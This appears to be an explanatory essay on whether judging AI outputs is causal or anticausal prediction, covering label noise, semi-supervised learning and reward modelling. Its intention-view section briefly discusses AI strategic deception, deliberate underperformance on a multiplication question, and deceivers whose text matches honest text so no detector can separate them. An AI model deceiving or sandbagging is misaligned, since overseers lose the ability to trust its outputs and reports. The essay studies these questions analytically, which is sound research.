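# Is judging the quality of AI outputs a causal or an anticausal prediction task?

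## The question and the ideas it rests on

Judging an AI output means deciding whether a finished piece of text, code or a record of actions is correct, helpful, safe or good by some other standard. Developers do this to compare models and to train new ones, and they often use other AI models as judges because people are slow and expensive. In statistical terms, the judge predicts a label from the output. Researchers who study causation call a prediction causal if it goes from a cause to its effect, and anticausal if it goes from an effect back to its cause. The direction matters in practice because a well-known principle links it to how useful unlabelled examples are, meaning those nobody has judged.

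Suppose a company has 100,000 answers that a language model wrote to programming questions. Experts cost too much, so a small, cheap model marks each answer "correct" or "incorrect". Some of the marks are wrong, and nobody knows which. The language model can write a million more answers for very little money. Could the company find the cheap model's mistakes by studying the answers closely, without collecting any more marks?

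The policy is the AI model, treated as a probability distribution P(X | Q) over outputs X given a prompt Q. The clean label is an output's actual quality under a stated standard, such as "passes every test in the specification". The noisy label is a judge's verdict, which may differ from the clean label.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Q | the prompt |
| X | the output |
| Y | the clean label |
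| Ỹ | the noisy label |
| I | a latent intention: an unobserved aim that the policy holds before it writes and that shapes the output |
| T | the true answer to the prompt |

The letters X, Y and Ỹ come from research on label noise, such as *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2021). Papers on reward models, which are trained on judgments to score outputs, often use the letters differently. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), for example, uses X for the prompt and Y for the response.

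A judge can reject good outputs or approve bad ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and approves 30% of incorrect ones. If half the answers are correct, this judge will approve 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of them on average. An evaluator who knows both error rates can calculate the true share of correct answers from the approval rate, but can't tell from this which verdicts are wrong. Error rates can also vary from one output to the next. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) contrasts annotators who mistake wolves for huskies at roughly the same rate across photographs with doctors who misread blurry X-rays more often than clear ones. The second pattern, output-dependent label noise, is harder to correct. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*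 (2026) allows for it in AI judges, whose reliability may differ across regions of the output space.

The judge reads the output before giving a verdict, so the verdict, which is the noisy label, is always an effect of the output. Editing the output may change the verdict, but overruling the verdict does not change the output. Yao and colleagues accordingly draw an arrow from the output X to the noisy label Ỹ, and another from the clean label Y to Ỹ, even in a model where Y comes before X. Predicting a judge's verdict is therefore causal prediction on every view, and the disagreement is about the clean label.

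### Causal and anticausal prediction

The terms "causal" and "anticausal" come from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012), which gives an example of each. The causal example is gene splicing. Before a cell builds a protein, it cuts some stretches out of its working copy of the gene and splices the rest together. The genetic sequence helps to determine where the cuts fall, so a program that predicts the splicing pattern from the sequence predicts an effect from its cause. The anticausal example is handwriting recognition. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention produces a hand movement that leaves an image. A program that predicts the intended digit from the image predicts a cause from its effect.

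*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) defines causation by intervention, so that X has a causal effect on Y if setting X to one value rather than another changes the distribution of Y. For example, telling someone who meant to write a 7 to write a 4 instead changes the image, but retouching the image to look like a 4 doesn't change which digit the writer meant.

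The same kind of data can arise in more than one way, however. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) describes three procedures for making a set of labelled digits. If an experimenter gives a writer a list of digits to produce, the label causes the image. If the writer chooses the digits and records each choice, that choice influences both the image and the label, which makes it their common cause. If a person classifies finished images, the image causes the label.

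All three procedures could yield the same files. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) makes the general point, for the two pure directions, that the causal and anticausal descriptions fit the observations from a single setting equally well. Telling them apart requires knowing how the labels came about. That is usually documented for digits, but it is debatable for labels such as "correct" or "helpful" applied to a language model's text. Such a label may be a fact about the finished text, determined by the text however it was produced. Or it may name something that existed before the text and influenced it, such as an aim or a piece of knowledge.

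### Independence of cause and mechanism

An example from Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrates the principle that makes the causal direction important. Weather stations in Austria and Switzerland record their altitude and average temperature. The spread of altitudes differs between the two countries, but the physical process that makes high places cold is much the same in both. Someone who learned the process in Austria could use it in Switzerland, and they would learn nothing new about it from a list of Swiss altitudes without temperatures.

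Independence of cause and mechanism is the assumption that, in general, the distribution of a cause, P(cause), carries no information about the process that turns it into its effect, P(effect | cause). This means that changing one of the two distributions leaves the other unchanged, and that knowing one does not help to work out the other. The second condition can be made precise through Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given description. Cause and mechanism are independent if the shortest description of one does not shorten the description of the other. The cause and effect themselves can still be statistically dependent. For example, altitude and temperature are strongly correlated, even though the distribution of altitudes carries no information about how altitude affects temperature.

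Semi-supervised learning, which means learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, depends on exactly the information that the principle rules out. Suppose that the output causes the label. The joint distribution then splits into cause and mechanism as

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X).

The task is to estimate P(Y | X). Unlabelled outputs improve only the estimate of P(X), which by assumption contains no information about P(Y | X). Schölkopf and colleagues concluded in 2012 that semi-supervised learning is therefore "pointless" when predicting effects from causes. This is a serious limitation for AI outputs, because a policy can generate as many unlabelled outputs as the budget allows, but even perfect knowledge of P(X | Q) would not help predict their labels.

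If the label causes the output, cause and mechanism are P(Y) and P(X | Y), and the unlabelled outputs come from a mixture of the two:

P(X) = Σ P(Y = y) · P(X | Y = y), summed over the possible labels y.

The learner still wants P(Y | X), which by Bayes' rule is P(X | Y) · P(Y) / P(X). P(X) and P(Y | X) both depend on P(X | Y) and P(Y), so P(X) can carry information about P(Y | X). For example, let a cause c be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the effect be e = c². Squaring pushes small numbers together, so the effects crowd near zero, and the share of effects below any value e is √e. The rule for getting from the effect back to the cause is also √e. A learner who knew only that the cause was evenly spread and that the effect rises with it could therefore work out the whole rule from a large set of unlabelled effects.

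Real problems are rarely so simple, and the learner needs some assumption that links the shape of P(X) to the labels. The most familiar is the cluster assumption, which says that examples in the same cluster share a label. Handwritten 7s look alike because each writer meant to write a 7, so the clusters in a set of unlabelled images are likely to correspond to digits. Schölkopf and colleagues claimed only that unlabelled data may help in the anticausal direction. They proposed the contrast between the two directions as a hypothesis and supported it with a re-analysis of published benchmarks. *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* (Moore, Shim and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same contrast and extends it to mixed cases, where some features cause the label and others are effects of it.

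### Two worlds with the same data

An example with 100 outputs shows what this means for a judge's errors. The outputs are all of one recognisable kind: answers to similar questions, in the same format and style, with lengths that range from short to long without a gap. The judge approves the 80 shorter answers and rejects the 20 longest. Two explanations fit these verdicts.

| | 80 shorter answers | 20 longest answers | Judge's mistakes |
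|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | approved | rejected | |
| World A | good | good | 20 |
| World B | good | bad | 0 |

In world A every answer is good and the judge goes wrong on long ones. In world B the long answers really are bad and the judge makes no mistakes. The probability that the judge rejects an output x is

P(reject | x) = P(good | x) · P(reject | good, x) + P(bad | x) · P(reject | bad, x).

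For a long answer, this equals 1 × 1 + 0 in world A and 0 + 1 × 1 in world B. The two worlds have the same outputs and verdicts, so collecting more of either would not distinguish them. This is an instance of a general result. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, proved that learning from noisy labels is impossible without some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data distribution.

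One such assumption is "kind reveals quality", which is the cluster assumption applied to outputs. It excludes world B, where a single kind contains both good and bad answers. If quality produced the outputs, there is a reason to accept this assumption. World B would then require one process that produces good answers only up to a certain length, and another that produces bad answers only from that length on. The two would also have to occur in just the right proportion for the distribution of lengths to show no step at the cut. If the share of bad answers were 30% instead of 20%, with both processes unchanged, the number of answers just below the cut would fall by an eighth and the number just above it would rise by half, so a plot of the lengths would show a step. The independence of P(Y) and P(X | Y) gives no reason to expect the right proportion, so world B would require a coincidence,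 while world A needs only one process and no coincidence.

The argument alone is not quite enough to establish world A. A third world, in which all 100 answers are bad and the judge is wrong about 80 of them, is equally consistent with the answers being of one kind. Yao and colleagues met this difficulty in a toy dataset of two crescent-shaped clusters, where a learner can find the clusters without labels but can't tell which class each one is. Here we have to use the judge's verdicts to decide whether the answers are good or bad, which requires the modest further assumption that the judge is right more often than wrong about the kind as a whole.

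Now suppose quality is a function of the finished output. Long answers may be bad because they contain more steps and therefore more mistakes, or because the standard asks for brevity. A rule that separates good from bad at some length can divide a smooth spread of answers without any coincidence, because the policy produced the spread, the standard set the rule, and neither was fitted to the other. Both worlds have the same P(X) and the same verdicts, so the data, including the fact that the answers are all of one kind, should not change the odds between world A and world B.

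Length is only a stand-in for whatever feature misleads a judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured verbosity bias in 21 AI judges and found it below 0.011 in every one, far less than studies reported in 2023. The bias may be larger in weak judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) used a different probe and found that padding answers with harmless text produced a bias of 0.547 in the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 in the stronger MiniMax.

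### A cap on the judge's errors

A different assumption, which doesn't concern how the outputs arose, would also decide the case. It is that the judge's chance of error on every output is below some limit that is itself below one half. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, presents this condition under its usual name, Massart noise. With two possible labels, the verdict the judge would give most often on an output is then correct. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, proved a more general version for any number of labels. The limit has to hold for each output, so a low average error rate is not enough.

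Applied to the 100 answers, the cap favors world B. If the judge errs at most 40% of the time on any answer, and errs independently on each, the chance that it wrongly rejects 20 good answers in a row is at most 0.4 to the power 20, about one in 90 million. The cap and "kind reveals quality" therefore lead to opposite conclusions from the same verdicts, so someone who wants to correct a judge here has to say which of them is false.

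The cap fails when something systematically misleads the judge. In world A the judge is wrong about long answers every time, so asking it again only repeats the mistake. Diochnos notes that this can happen when a previously trained model supplies the labels, since it may be biased on part of the domain and err there more than half the time. Zhu and colleagues show that, with two possible labels, if the noisy labels may be misleading on a share ε of the examples, no method that learns from those labels alone can guarantee an excess error below ε/2. If 20 answers in 100 are doubtful, the bound is 10 mistakes, the same as the average from tossing a coin for each of the 20.

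Even current AI judges that are accurate overall give reason to doubt the cap. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), 60 judge designs classified answers as correct or incorrect with an average accuracy of 96.5%. On the items where the judges came close to full agreement, some designs erred only by approving incorrect answers and others only by rejecting correct ones. An average of 96.5% could equally come from a judge that is slightly unreliable everywhere or from one that is always wrong about a particular 3.5% of answers.

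Repeated votes help to tell these apart. If a judge were right 60% of the time on every item, with independent errors, a majority of five votes would be right 68% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tried this with Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers, and accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. A judge whose accuracy stays below 50% must be wrong more often than right on at least some items. Different judges can also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that a specialised judging model had made with high confidence, and the median verdict of three large language models gave the same wrong answer on 73 of them.

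## The causal view: quality is a function of the finished output

On the causal view, the prompt and the finished output together settle the clean label:

Y = f(Q, X).

Here f is the standard, a rule that takes a prompt and an output and returns a label such as "correct". The author is not an input to f. A program that sorts a list properly is correct whether an expert, a student or a language model wrote it, regardless of what the author knew or wanted.

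Some labels depend on more than the text, so the general form leaves room for chance. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) writes the causal setting as two equations, which with a prompt added become

X := g(Q, N_X) and Y := f(Q, X, N_Y).

The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left. N_X is everything other than the prompt that affects the output, such as the random draws a language model makes as it picks each word. N_Y is everything other than the prompt and the output that affects the label, such as who reads the answer. The causal view requires N_X and N_Y to be independent, so that N_X can affect the label only through the output.

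### Three tests

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes an intervention as setting a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other causal process alone. This can change the variable's effects but not its causes, so retouching a handwritten 7 does not change which digit the writer intended.

Applied to judging, this idea gives an edit test and a relabel test. In the edit test, we alter the output by hand and check whether the label can change. In the relabel test, we alter the label by a route that bypasses the output and check whether the output changes. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) defines causal direction by the same two interventions. It is also useful to run an author-swap test, in which we replace the author with another who produced exactly the same text for the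 same prompt and check whether the label can differ.

| Causal structure | Edit the output: can the label change? | Change the label: can the output change? | Swap the author: can the label differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output causes the label | yes | no | no |
| The label causes the output | no | yes | yes |
| A common cause produces both | no | no | yes |
| The output causes the label, and a common cause also affects both | yes | no | yes |

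Swapping the author matters when the label comes first. In handwriting, for example, one person meaning to write a 1 and another meaning to write a 7 can leave the same stroke on the page. The author-swap test is needed because editing and relabelling give the same results in the bottom row of the table as in the top row. Schölkopf and colleagues limited their 2012 argument to the case with no unobserved common cause, so the test checks a condition that argument depends on.

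### "Correct", "helpful" and "safe"

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list. Changing one "greater than" sign to "less than" makes the function return the smallest number, which changes its label from correct to incorrect. The relabel test is harder to apply, because nobody can make a working function incorrect without changing either the function or the task. The closest alternative is to change the standard. If the client later decides that an empty list must return zero instead of an error, a correct function may become incorrect even though its text hasn't changed. Who wrote the function doesn't matter, because a novice who guesses the direction of the sign and an expert who works it out produce the same function, which passes the same tests.

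"Helpful" looks harder, because it may depend on what a reader does later. For example, an answer about a broken printer might count as helpful if the reader gets the printer working. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) defines a function Yᵢ(x) for each reader i, which is the response that reader would have to any text x. It then defines g(x) as the average response if everyone in the population read x. Because g(x) averages over readers, it doesn't depend on which individual reads the text, so helpfulness to a population is again a function of the text.

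The tests then give the same results as before. Deleting a crucial step from the answer causes fewer readers to succeed. If a technician fixes the printer an hour after the answer is finished, the reader's outcome changes but the answer does not. The author-swap test needs one qualification, since people may follow advice more readily if they believe an engineer wrote it. A name the reader sees therefore belongs in X, as part of what the reader receives. An author the reader knows nothing about can affect the outcome only through the text.

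The causal view is more complicated when the people who judge the answers also wrote the prompts. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* gives the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also tend to like such answers. Their expertise is a common cause of the output and the label, but it influences the output only through the prompt. If the policy receives no information about the user except the prompt, differences among answers to the same prompt carry no information about who asked. A company could therefore learn something about its users, and so about what they find helpful, by collecting more prompts, but not by generating more answers to the same prompts.

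"Safe" behaves like "correct" when the standard concerns content, for example "contains no working instructions for making a poison". Removing the quantities from a recipe can make it safe. If a regulator adds a substance to the list of poisons, some texts become unsafe without changing. A recipe is equally unsafe whether a chemistry teacher or a would-be poisoner types it out. People also use "safe" to mean that an output serves no harmful aim. That label fails the author-swap test, and the intention view starts from it.

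### What comes first

Jin and colleagues also offer a rule that needs no interventions. If people produce one variable and then use it to produce another, the first is typically the cause. The order alone is not enough, because a common cause can also produce two variables one after the other.

Under this rule, summarising an article is a causal task, because someone reads the article and then writes the summary. Guessing an attribute of the author from a text is anticausal. Question answering can be either. SQuAD's annotators started with a passage and wrote questions that it answers, so the answers came first. For Natural Questions, the researchers started with search queries and collected answers afterwards. Predicting answers from questions is therefore anticausal on SQuAD and causal on Natural Questions.

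Judging the quality of an output is a causal task because the output exists before anybody labels it. Jin and colleagues apply the same reasoning even to classifying a writer's intent. They treat the task as causal when other people read the finished texts and annotate the intent, and as anticausal when writers state their intent before writing.

In that example, the annotators guessed the intent after the text was written, but the intent itself came before the text. The rule therefore settles only the causal direction of the recorded label. For a judge, this is the noisy label Ỹ, and nobody disputes that Ỹ is an effect of the output. To reach the same conclusion about the clean label, the causal view needs the further premise that the quality itself does not exist until the output does.

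The causal view is plausible when the label is "correct". The true answer T exists before anyone replies, but a particular reply X can't be correct or incorrect until it is written. X is correct if it matches T, and T depends only on the prompt Q, so the label has the form f(Q, X). By contrast, a film reviewer likes or dislikes the film before writing the review, so Jin and colleagues class predicting a review's sentiment as anticausal.

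### The graphs that reward-modelling researchers draw

Several papers on training reward models draw the causal view's arrow. In the graph of *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, a prompt Q and two candidate outputs X and X′ lead to two unobserved rewards, r(Q, X) and r(Q, X′), and the rewards lead to a recorded preference. The paper treats the prompt and outputs like the treatment in a medical trial and the preference like the patient's response. The probability that a person prefers X is

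P(X preferred to X′) = σ(r(Q, X) − r(Q, X′)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, so preferences of this kind can show which of two answers is better but not whether both are bad. The paper also lists factual correctness among the features that the prompt and the output jointly determine, which is the causal view of "correct" in other words.

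Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, divide an answer's features into causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. In their model, the true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes. They explicitly assume that this relationship passes the author-swap test, meaning it would stay the same if someone repeated the whole process with a different labeller or answer generator.

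Their training method, Crome, applies the edit test. A language model rewrites an answer so that one causal attribute gets better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also takes pairs of answers and, without changing their text, replaces the question with an unrelated one. The reward model learns to score such a pair as a tie because neither answer is relevant any more, which reflects the role of Q in f(Q, X). On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, Crome improved average accuracy by up to 5.4%, safety by up to 13.2% and reasoning by up to 7.2%. These gains are some evidence that editing an answer and changing its label to match teaches a model something true about quality. They are little evidence on whether a common cause is also at work, because the method assumes that the relationship is stable.

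Lin and colleagues come closer to establishing the causal direction by experiment. When readers choose what to read, their attitudes can affect both which texts they rate and how they rate them. People who use hate speech, for example, are more likely to read hateful texts and to rate them well. Crowdsourcing platforms can avoid this confounding by assigning texts to annotators at random. The text is then independent of the full set of responses that the annotator would give to every possible text, so the association between texts and ratings in the data is causal. This supports the causal view for any label that consists of readers' responses, but not for other kinds of label, because randomising who reads a text doesn't affect what led the author to write it.

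### Why unlabelled outputs drop out

The consequence for judging follows from a short calculation, which Liang, Mukherjee and West (2007), in *The Use of Unlabeled Data in Predictive Modeling*, set out for prediction problems in general. Fix a prompt. Let θ describe P(X), the policy's distribution over outputs, and let φ describe P(Y | X), the rule that links outputs to clean labels. A learner has some labelled outputs, X_L with labels Y_L, and a large set of unlabelled outputs X_U. By Bayes' theorem, what the learner should believe about θ and φ after seeing the data is

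p(θ, φ | data) ∝ p(θ, φ) · P(Y_L | X_L, φ) · P(X_L | θ) · P(X_U | θ).

The unlabelled outputs appear only in the last factor, which contains θ and not φ. They can affect beliefs about φ only through the prior p(θ, φ), which expresses what the learner thought beforehand about how the two are related. If the learner considered them unrelated, the prior factorises as p(θ)p(φ), and the right-hand side splits into two parts:

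[p(φ) · P(Y_L | X_L, φ)] × [p(θ) · P(X_L | θ) · P(X_U | θ)].

The left-hand bracket contains all the learner's information about φ, and X_U does not appear in it. Seeger's *A Taxonomy for Semi-Supervised Learning Methods* (2009) gives the same derivation and adds that even knowing P(X) exactly would not change beliefs about φ.

If the prior does not factorise, unlabelled outputs can greatly change a learner's beliefs about quality. Suppose a learner wants to know whether long answers are bad, and the distribution of answer lengths has either one hump or two. A learner with a factorised prior gives "long answers are bad" a probability of 0.5 whatever the shape, so a large unlabelled sample with one hump leaves that probability at 0.5. Another learner considers the two shapes equally likely and gives the claim a probability of 0.9 if there are two humps and 0.2 if there is one, so this learner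 starts at 0.55. The same sample lowers that probability to 0.2 without any labels.

Whether the second learner is better off depends on whether the assumed link is real. Seeger warns that if it is not, a prior that links φ tightly to θ can concentrate belief on the wrong rules, so that unlabelled data do harm. He notes that such failures also occur unexpectedly in practice.

Liang and colleagues simulated a case in which P(x) and P(y | x) are linked. They drew 175 points from a mixture of three bell-shaped clouds, each with its own position and its own relationship between x and y. The positions and sizes of the clouds therefore affect both P(x) and P(y | x). The researchers kept the y values only for points with x between −1 and 1, and adding the remaining points without their y values improved the predictions. The cloud that a point belongs to is a common cause of its x and its y.

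The causal view does not by itself imply a factorised prior. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of theoretical results, lists the argument under "impossibility because of causal direction", but the argument also requires the independence of cause and mechanism. That independence can fail even when all three tests favor the causal view. Suppose the standard is originality, and an output counts as original if few of the policy's other outputs resemble it. Editing a text can make it original, and the author's state of mind is irrelevant. But the standard depends on P(X), so a large set of unlabelled outputs nearly determines the labels.

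The dependence can also run the other way, with the cause adapted to the mechanism. Jin and colleagues give the example of a classroom, where someone who knows the person answering may adjust the question to suit them. A policy shaped by earlier judgments is similar, and that case is discussed under the training view. Whether unlabelled outputs are useful therefore depends on whether θ and φ are related, and causal direction gives a reason to expect that they are or that they aren't.

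A company with a cheap judge has only noisy labels, which adds a third unknown. Let ψ describe the judge's errors, so that the probability of a verdict ỹ on an output x is

P(ỹ | x) = Σ P(y | x, φ) · P(ỹ | x, y, ψ), summed over the possible clean labels y.

Unlabelled outputs can now be ignored if θ is unrelated to φ and ψ taken together, which is a stronger requirement. Suppose the judge tends to err on unusual outputs because its training included few like them. Even if the causal view is entirely right about the clean label, a large unlabelled sample would show which outputs are unusual, and therefore which verdicts deserve less trust, though not what the right verdicts are.

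Unlabelled outputs can still help estimate a policy's average quality, which depends on how often the policy produces each output and so involves θ as well as φ. Lin and colleagues train a predictor of readers' responses on labelled texts, apply it to a large number of texts generated by a language model, and use the labelled texts to correct for the predictor's errors. This makes the estimate of the model's average outcome more precise if the generated texts far outnumber the labelled ones and the predictor has some predictive power. A company could use this method to estimate its policy's average quality more precisely, but the method wouldn't help it identify which verdicts are mistaken.

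The survey contrasts features that cause an illness with symptoms, which are its effects, and describes a method that uses unlabelled data about the effects alone. For the label "helpful", the counterpart of a symptom would be the user's next message, which arises after the label and might thank the assistant or repeat the question. A company that keeps its conversation logs has that message, but it isn't available to a judge who sees only the finished output.

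### Is "correct" an effect at all?

The right answer to 17 × 24 is 408 as a matter of arithmetic, and nothing seems to cause it to be right. Similarly, a program's text and its specification logically determine whether the program meets the specification. Accounts that define causation through interventions usually require that one can set each variable separately from the others, a condition philosophers call independent fixability. A room temperature of −9°C can freeze a pipe, but it does not cause the temperature to be below zero, because nobody could set the room to −9°C without setting it below zero. The prompt and the output appear to determine correctness in the same way. With both held fixed, the label could change only if the standard did, which is why the relabel test changed the standard.

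The edit test does not answer the objection. Emmerson (2021), in *A Defence of Manipulationist Noncausal Explanation*, discusses an example from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. When Socrates dies, his wife Xanthippe becomes a widow. Someone could make her a widow by killing him, but not the reverse, so the dependence runs one way, as it does between cause and effect. Kim nevertheless denied that the death causes the widowhood, partly because the change would have to travel instantly across any distance between the couple. Emmerson argues, against the dominant position, that interventions can reveal non-causal dependence of this sort. If that is right, editing a program and seeing its correctness change proves that correctness depends on the text, but not that the text causes it.

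A defender of the causal view could choose the variables differently. *The Problem of Variable Choice* (Woodward, 2015) points out that researchers who use different variables can reach different conclusions about which causal relationships a system contains. If "correct" means "passes when this computer runs the tests", the label is an event. A physical process leads from the code to the result, and a hardware fault could interrupt it. A reader's success with a printer is also distinct from the text that helped. So the objection applies to "correct" and "safe" as properties of a text, but has little force against labels that record what happened next. *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward, 2011) also describes an interventionist framework for systems with supervenience, where some variables cannot change unless others do.

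A better reply is that the argument doesn't require the output to cause its correctness. The derivation used only the factorised prior, so it would still hold if correctness depended on the output without being caused by it, as a woman's widowhood depends on her husband's death. In *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2010) study the deterministic case, Y = f(X), and postulate that the distribution of X and the function f are independent. For a smoothly increasing f, they take this to mean that the peaks of P(X) do not tend to fall where f is steep. For a binary label, the counterpart would be that the boundary between good and bad outputs is independent of where outputs are dense or sparse. Under the cluster assumption, however, the boundary runs through the gaps between clusters.

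If we stop calling the relation causal, however, we need another reason to assume independence. Daniušis and colleagues justify their postulate by saying that the distribution and the function correspond to independent mechanisms of nature, but arithmetic is not a mechanism of nature. The assumption would be justified if nobody consulted the policy's outputs when setting the standard, and if nothing that reflects the standard shaped the policy. For multiplication, the first condition certainly holds, but the second is doubtful. If 900 of 1,000 sampled answers to 17 × 24 are 408, a person who cannot multiply has good reason to think that 408 is correct without seeing any labels. The label "correct" still passes the author-swap test, since 408 would be right whoever wrote it. But if the policy learned to multiply, its distribution over answers is related to f, and the prior should not factorise.

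## The intention view: the output expresses an aim that the label names

Some labels name what the author was trying to do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. "Deliberately underperforming" and "written to persuade" name aims too. On the intention view, the policy has an aim I before it writes, the aim shapes the output, and the label follows from the aim:

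X := g(Q, I, N_X) and Y = h(I).

The intention I causes the output X, so a judge who infers the label from the output is inferring a cause from its effect, as in handwritten digit recognition.

Suppose a model answers 398 when someone asks for 17 × 24. This is an honest mistake if the model can't multiply, but deliberate underperformance if it can and its aim is to look weaker than it is. The prompt and the text are the same in both cases, so the label "deliberately underperforming" fails the author-swap test. Correcting 398 to 408 afterwards doesn't change the model's aim, but a different aim would probably have produced a different answer. The label is therefore anticausal on all three tests. "Incorrect" is still a causal label, because it applies to 398 whatever the model's aim was.

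If labels name aims, the policy's outputs are a mixture with one component for each aim, so a large unlabelled sample might fall into clusters that match the aims. But this works only if different aims lead to different text. Skilled deceivers try to write as honest authors would, and if they produce each possible text exactly as often as honest authors do, the two components are identical and no amount of text will separate them.

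### Which came first, the stars or the review?

The best-studied parallel is sentiment analysis, which predicts a reviewer's star rating from the text of the review. Jin and colleagues class it as anticausal. Lyu, Jin and colleagues pointed out in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (2023) that the same text and rating can arise in three ways. The reviewer may choose the rating and then write a justification, or describe the experience and then decide on the rating, or an annotator may read the finished review and guess the rating.

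They turned each story into a prompt and tested all three on a version of GPT-3, using 5,000 Amazon reviews and 10,000 Yelp reviews. The three prompts were similarly accurate and produced the same rating for about 80% of the Yelp reviews. The stars-first prompt made the model more certain, with an average entropy of 0.33 (a measure of how spread out its predictions were), almost half that of the other two. This is weak evidence about how the reviews arose, because a story in which the stars already exist could make a model more confident about any review.

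A year later Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to sort individual reviews by direction. They relied on the peak-end rule from psychology, according to which people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. They reasoned that a quick verdict made before writing should follow this rule, while a reviewer who writes first should weigh everything equally. A program scored each sentence from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the actual stars with two predictions:

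- review first: the average of all the sentence scores
- stars first: the average of the most extreme score and the last score.

Each review counted as "review first" or "stars first", depending on which account fit it more closely. Of 34,851 Yelp reviews with at least five sentences, 56% counted as "review first" and 44% as "stars first". For app reviews, the figures were 39% and 61%.

One of their examples shows how fragile the sorting can be. A four-star review of a bar has sentence scores of 4.57, 4.67, 4.53, 4.20 and 1.60. The plain average, 3.9, is closer to four stars than the peak-end average, 3.1, so the review counts as review-first. But the last sentence only advises readers to ask for two dipping sauces, and the program seems to have wrongly scored it as a complaint. If that sentence had scored 4.5, the two predictions would have been almost tied, missing four stars by 0.5 and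 0.6.

The researchers then told language models one story or the other before asking them to predict the star ratings. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are higher when a model finds more of the reviews at each star level and wrongly assigns fewer others to that level.

| Model | Review-first data, matching story | Review-first data, wrong story | Stars-first data, matching story | Stars-first data, wrong story |
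|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-7B | 55.2 | 36.2 | 66.8 | 56.7 |
| GPT-3 | 38.4 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 74.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.6 | 52.9 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4 | 54.2 | 58.6 | 76.8 | 72.5 |

On stars-first data, the matching story helped three of these models and made no difference to GPT-3.5. It raised GPT-4's score well above the 62.6 it got with an ordinary prompt. But on review-first data, GPT-3 and GPT-4 did better with the story that didn't match. If the prompts worked by aligning the model with the true causal direction, the matching story should have worked better on both kinds of data.

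The sorting itself may explain part of the pattern. The method uses the star rating to infer whether the rating came first, without asking the reviewers. It labels a review stars-first when the rating fits a formula based on the review's most extreme sentence, and such ratings may be easy to predict however they arose. Every model in the table did better on this group with the wrong story than on the other group with either story. The peak-end rule also describes how people remember experiences, and a reviewer who writes first may still let the last sentence decide the stars. The 56–44 split is better read as describing two styles of review than as measuring causal direction.

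The direction also depends on which label we predict for a review. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) treats predicting a product review's quality from its text as a causal task. The text of a single review can be both an effect of the writer's opinion and a cause of the review's helpfulness to shoppers. An AI output can likewise have both an anticausal label, such as "written to persuade", and a causal one, such as "correct".

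### Outputs written to order

In some training data the label clearly came first, because the researchers set it. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) wanted pairs of answers in which one was better than the other, without paying anyone to compare them. They gave a model the same conversation twice, each time with a short description of the assistant. The two descriptions might differ only in the words "harmless" and "harmful". They recorded the answer to the "harmless" version as preferred, without scoring either answer, and trained a preference model on the pairs.

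The usual alternative draws two answers from the same prompt and asks a model which is better. The answers are often so similar that the model's choice is close to random. Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on a human rating scale where 4.5 is a tie. When a 7-billion-parameter model produced the training data, their method scored 5.62 for harmlessness and 5.88 for helpfulness. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were only 4.71 and 4.51. Setting the label in advance thus helped more with the smaller model, which was the poorer judge.

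The researchers know for certain which instruction produced each answer (the instruction plays the role of I), but not how good the answer is. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) notes that the "positive" answer need not be the better one, because models understand instructions imperfectly and generate text partly at random. The paper therefore also scores the finished answers, which again requires a judge. A company could similarly order a million deliberately wrong programs and have a label for each, but a judge trained on them might learn to recognise deliberate errors and still miss the ones the policy makes by accident.

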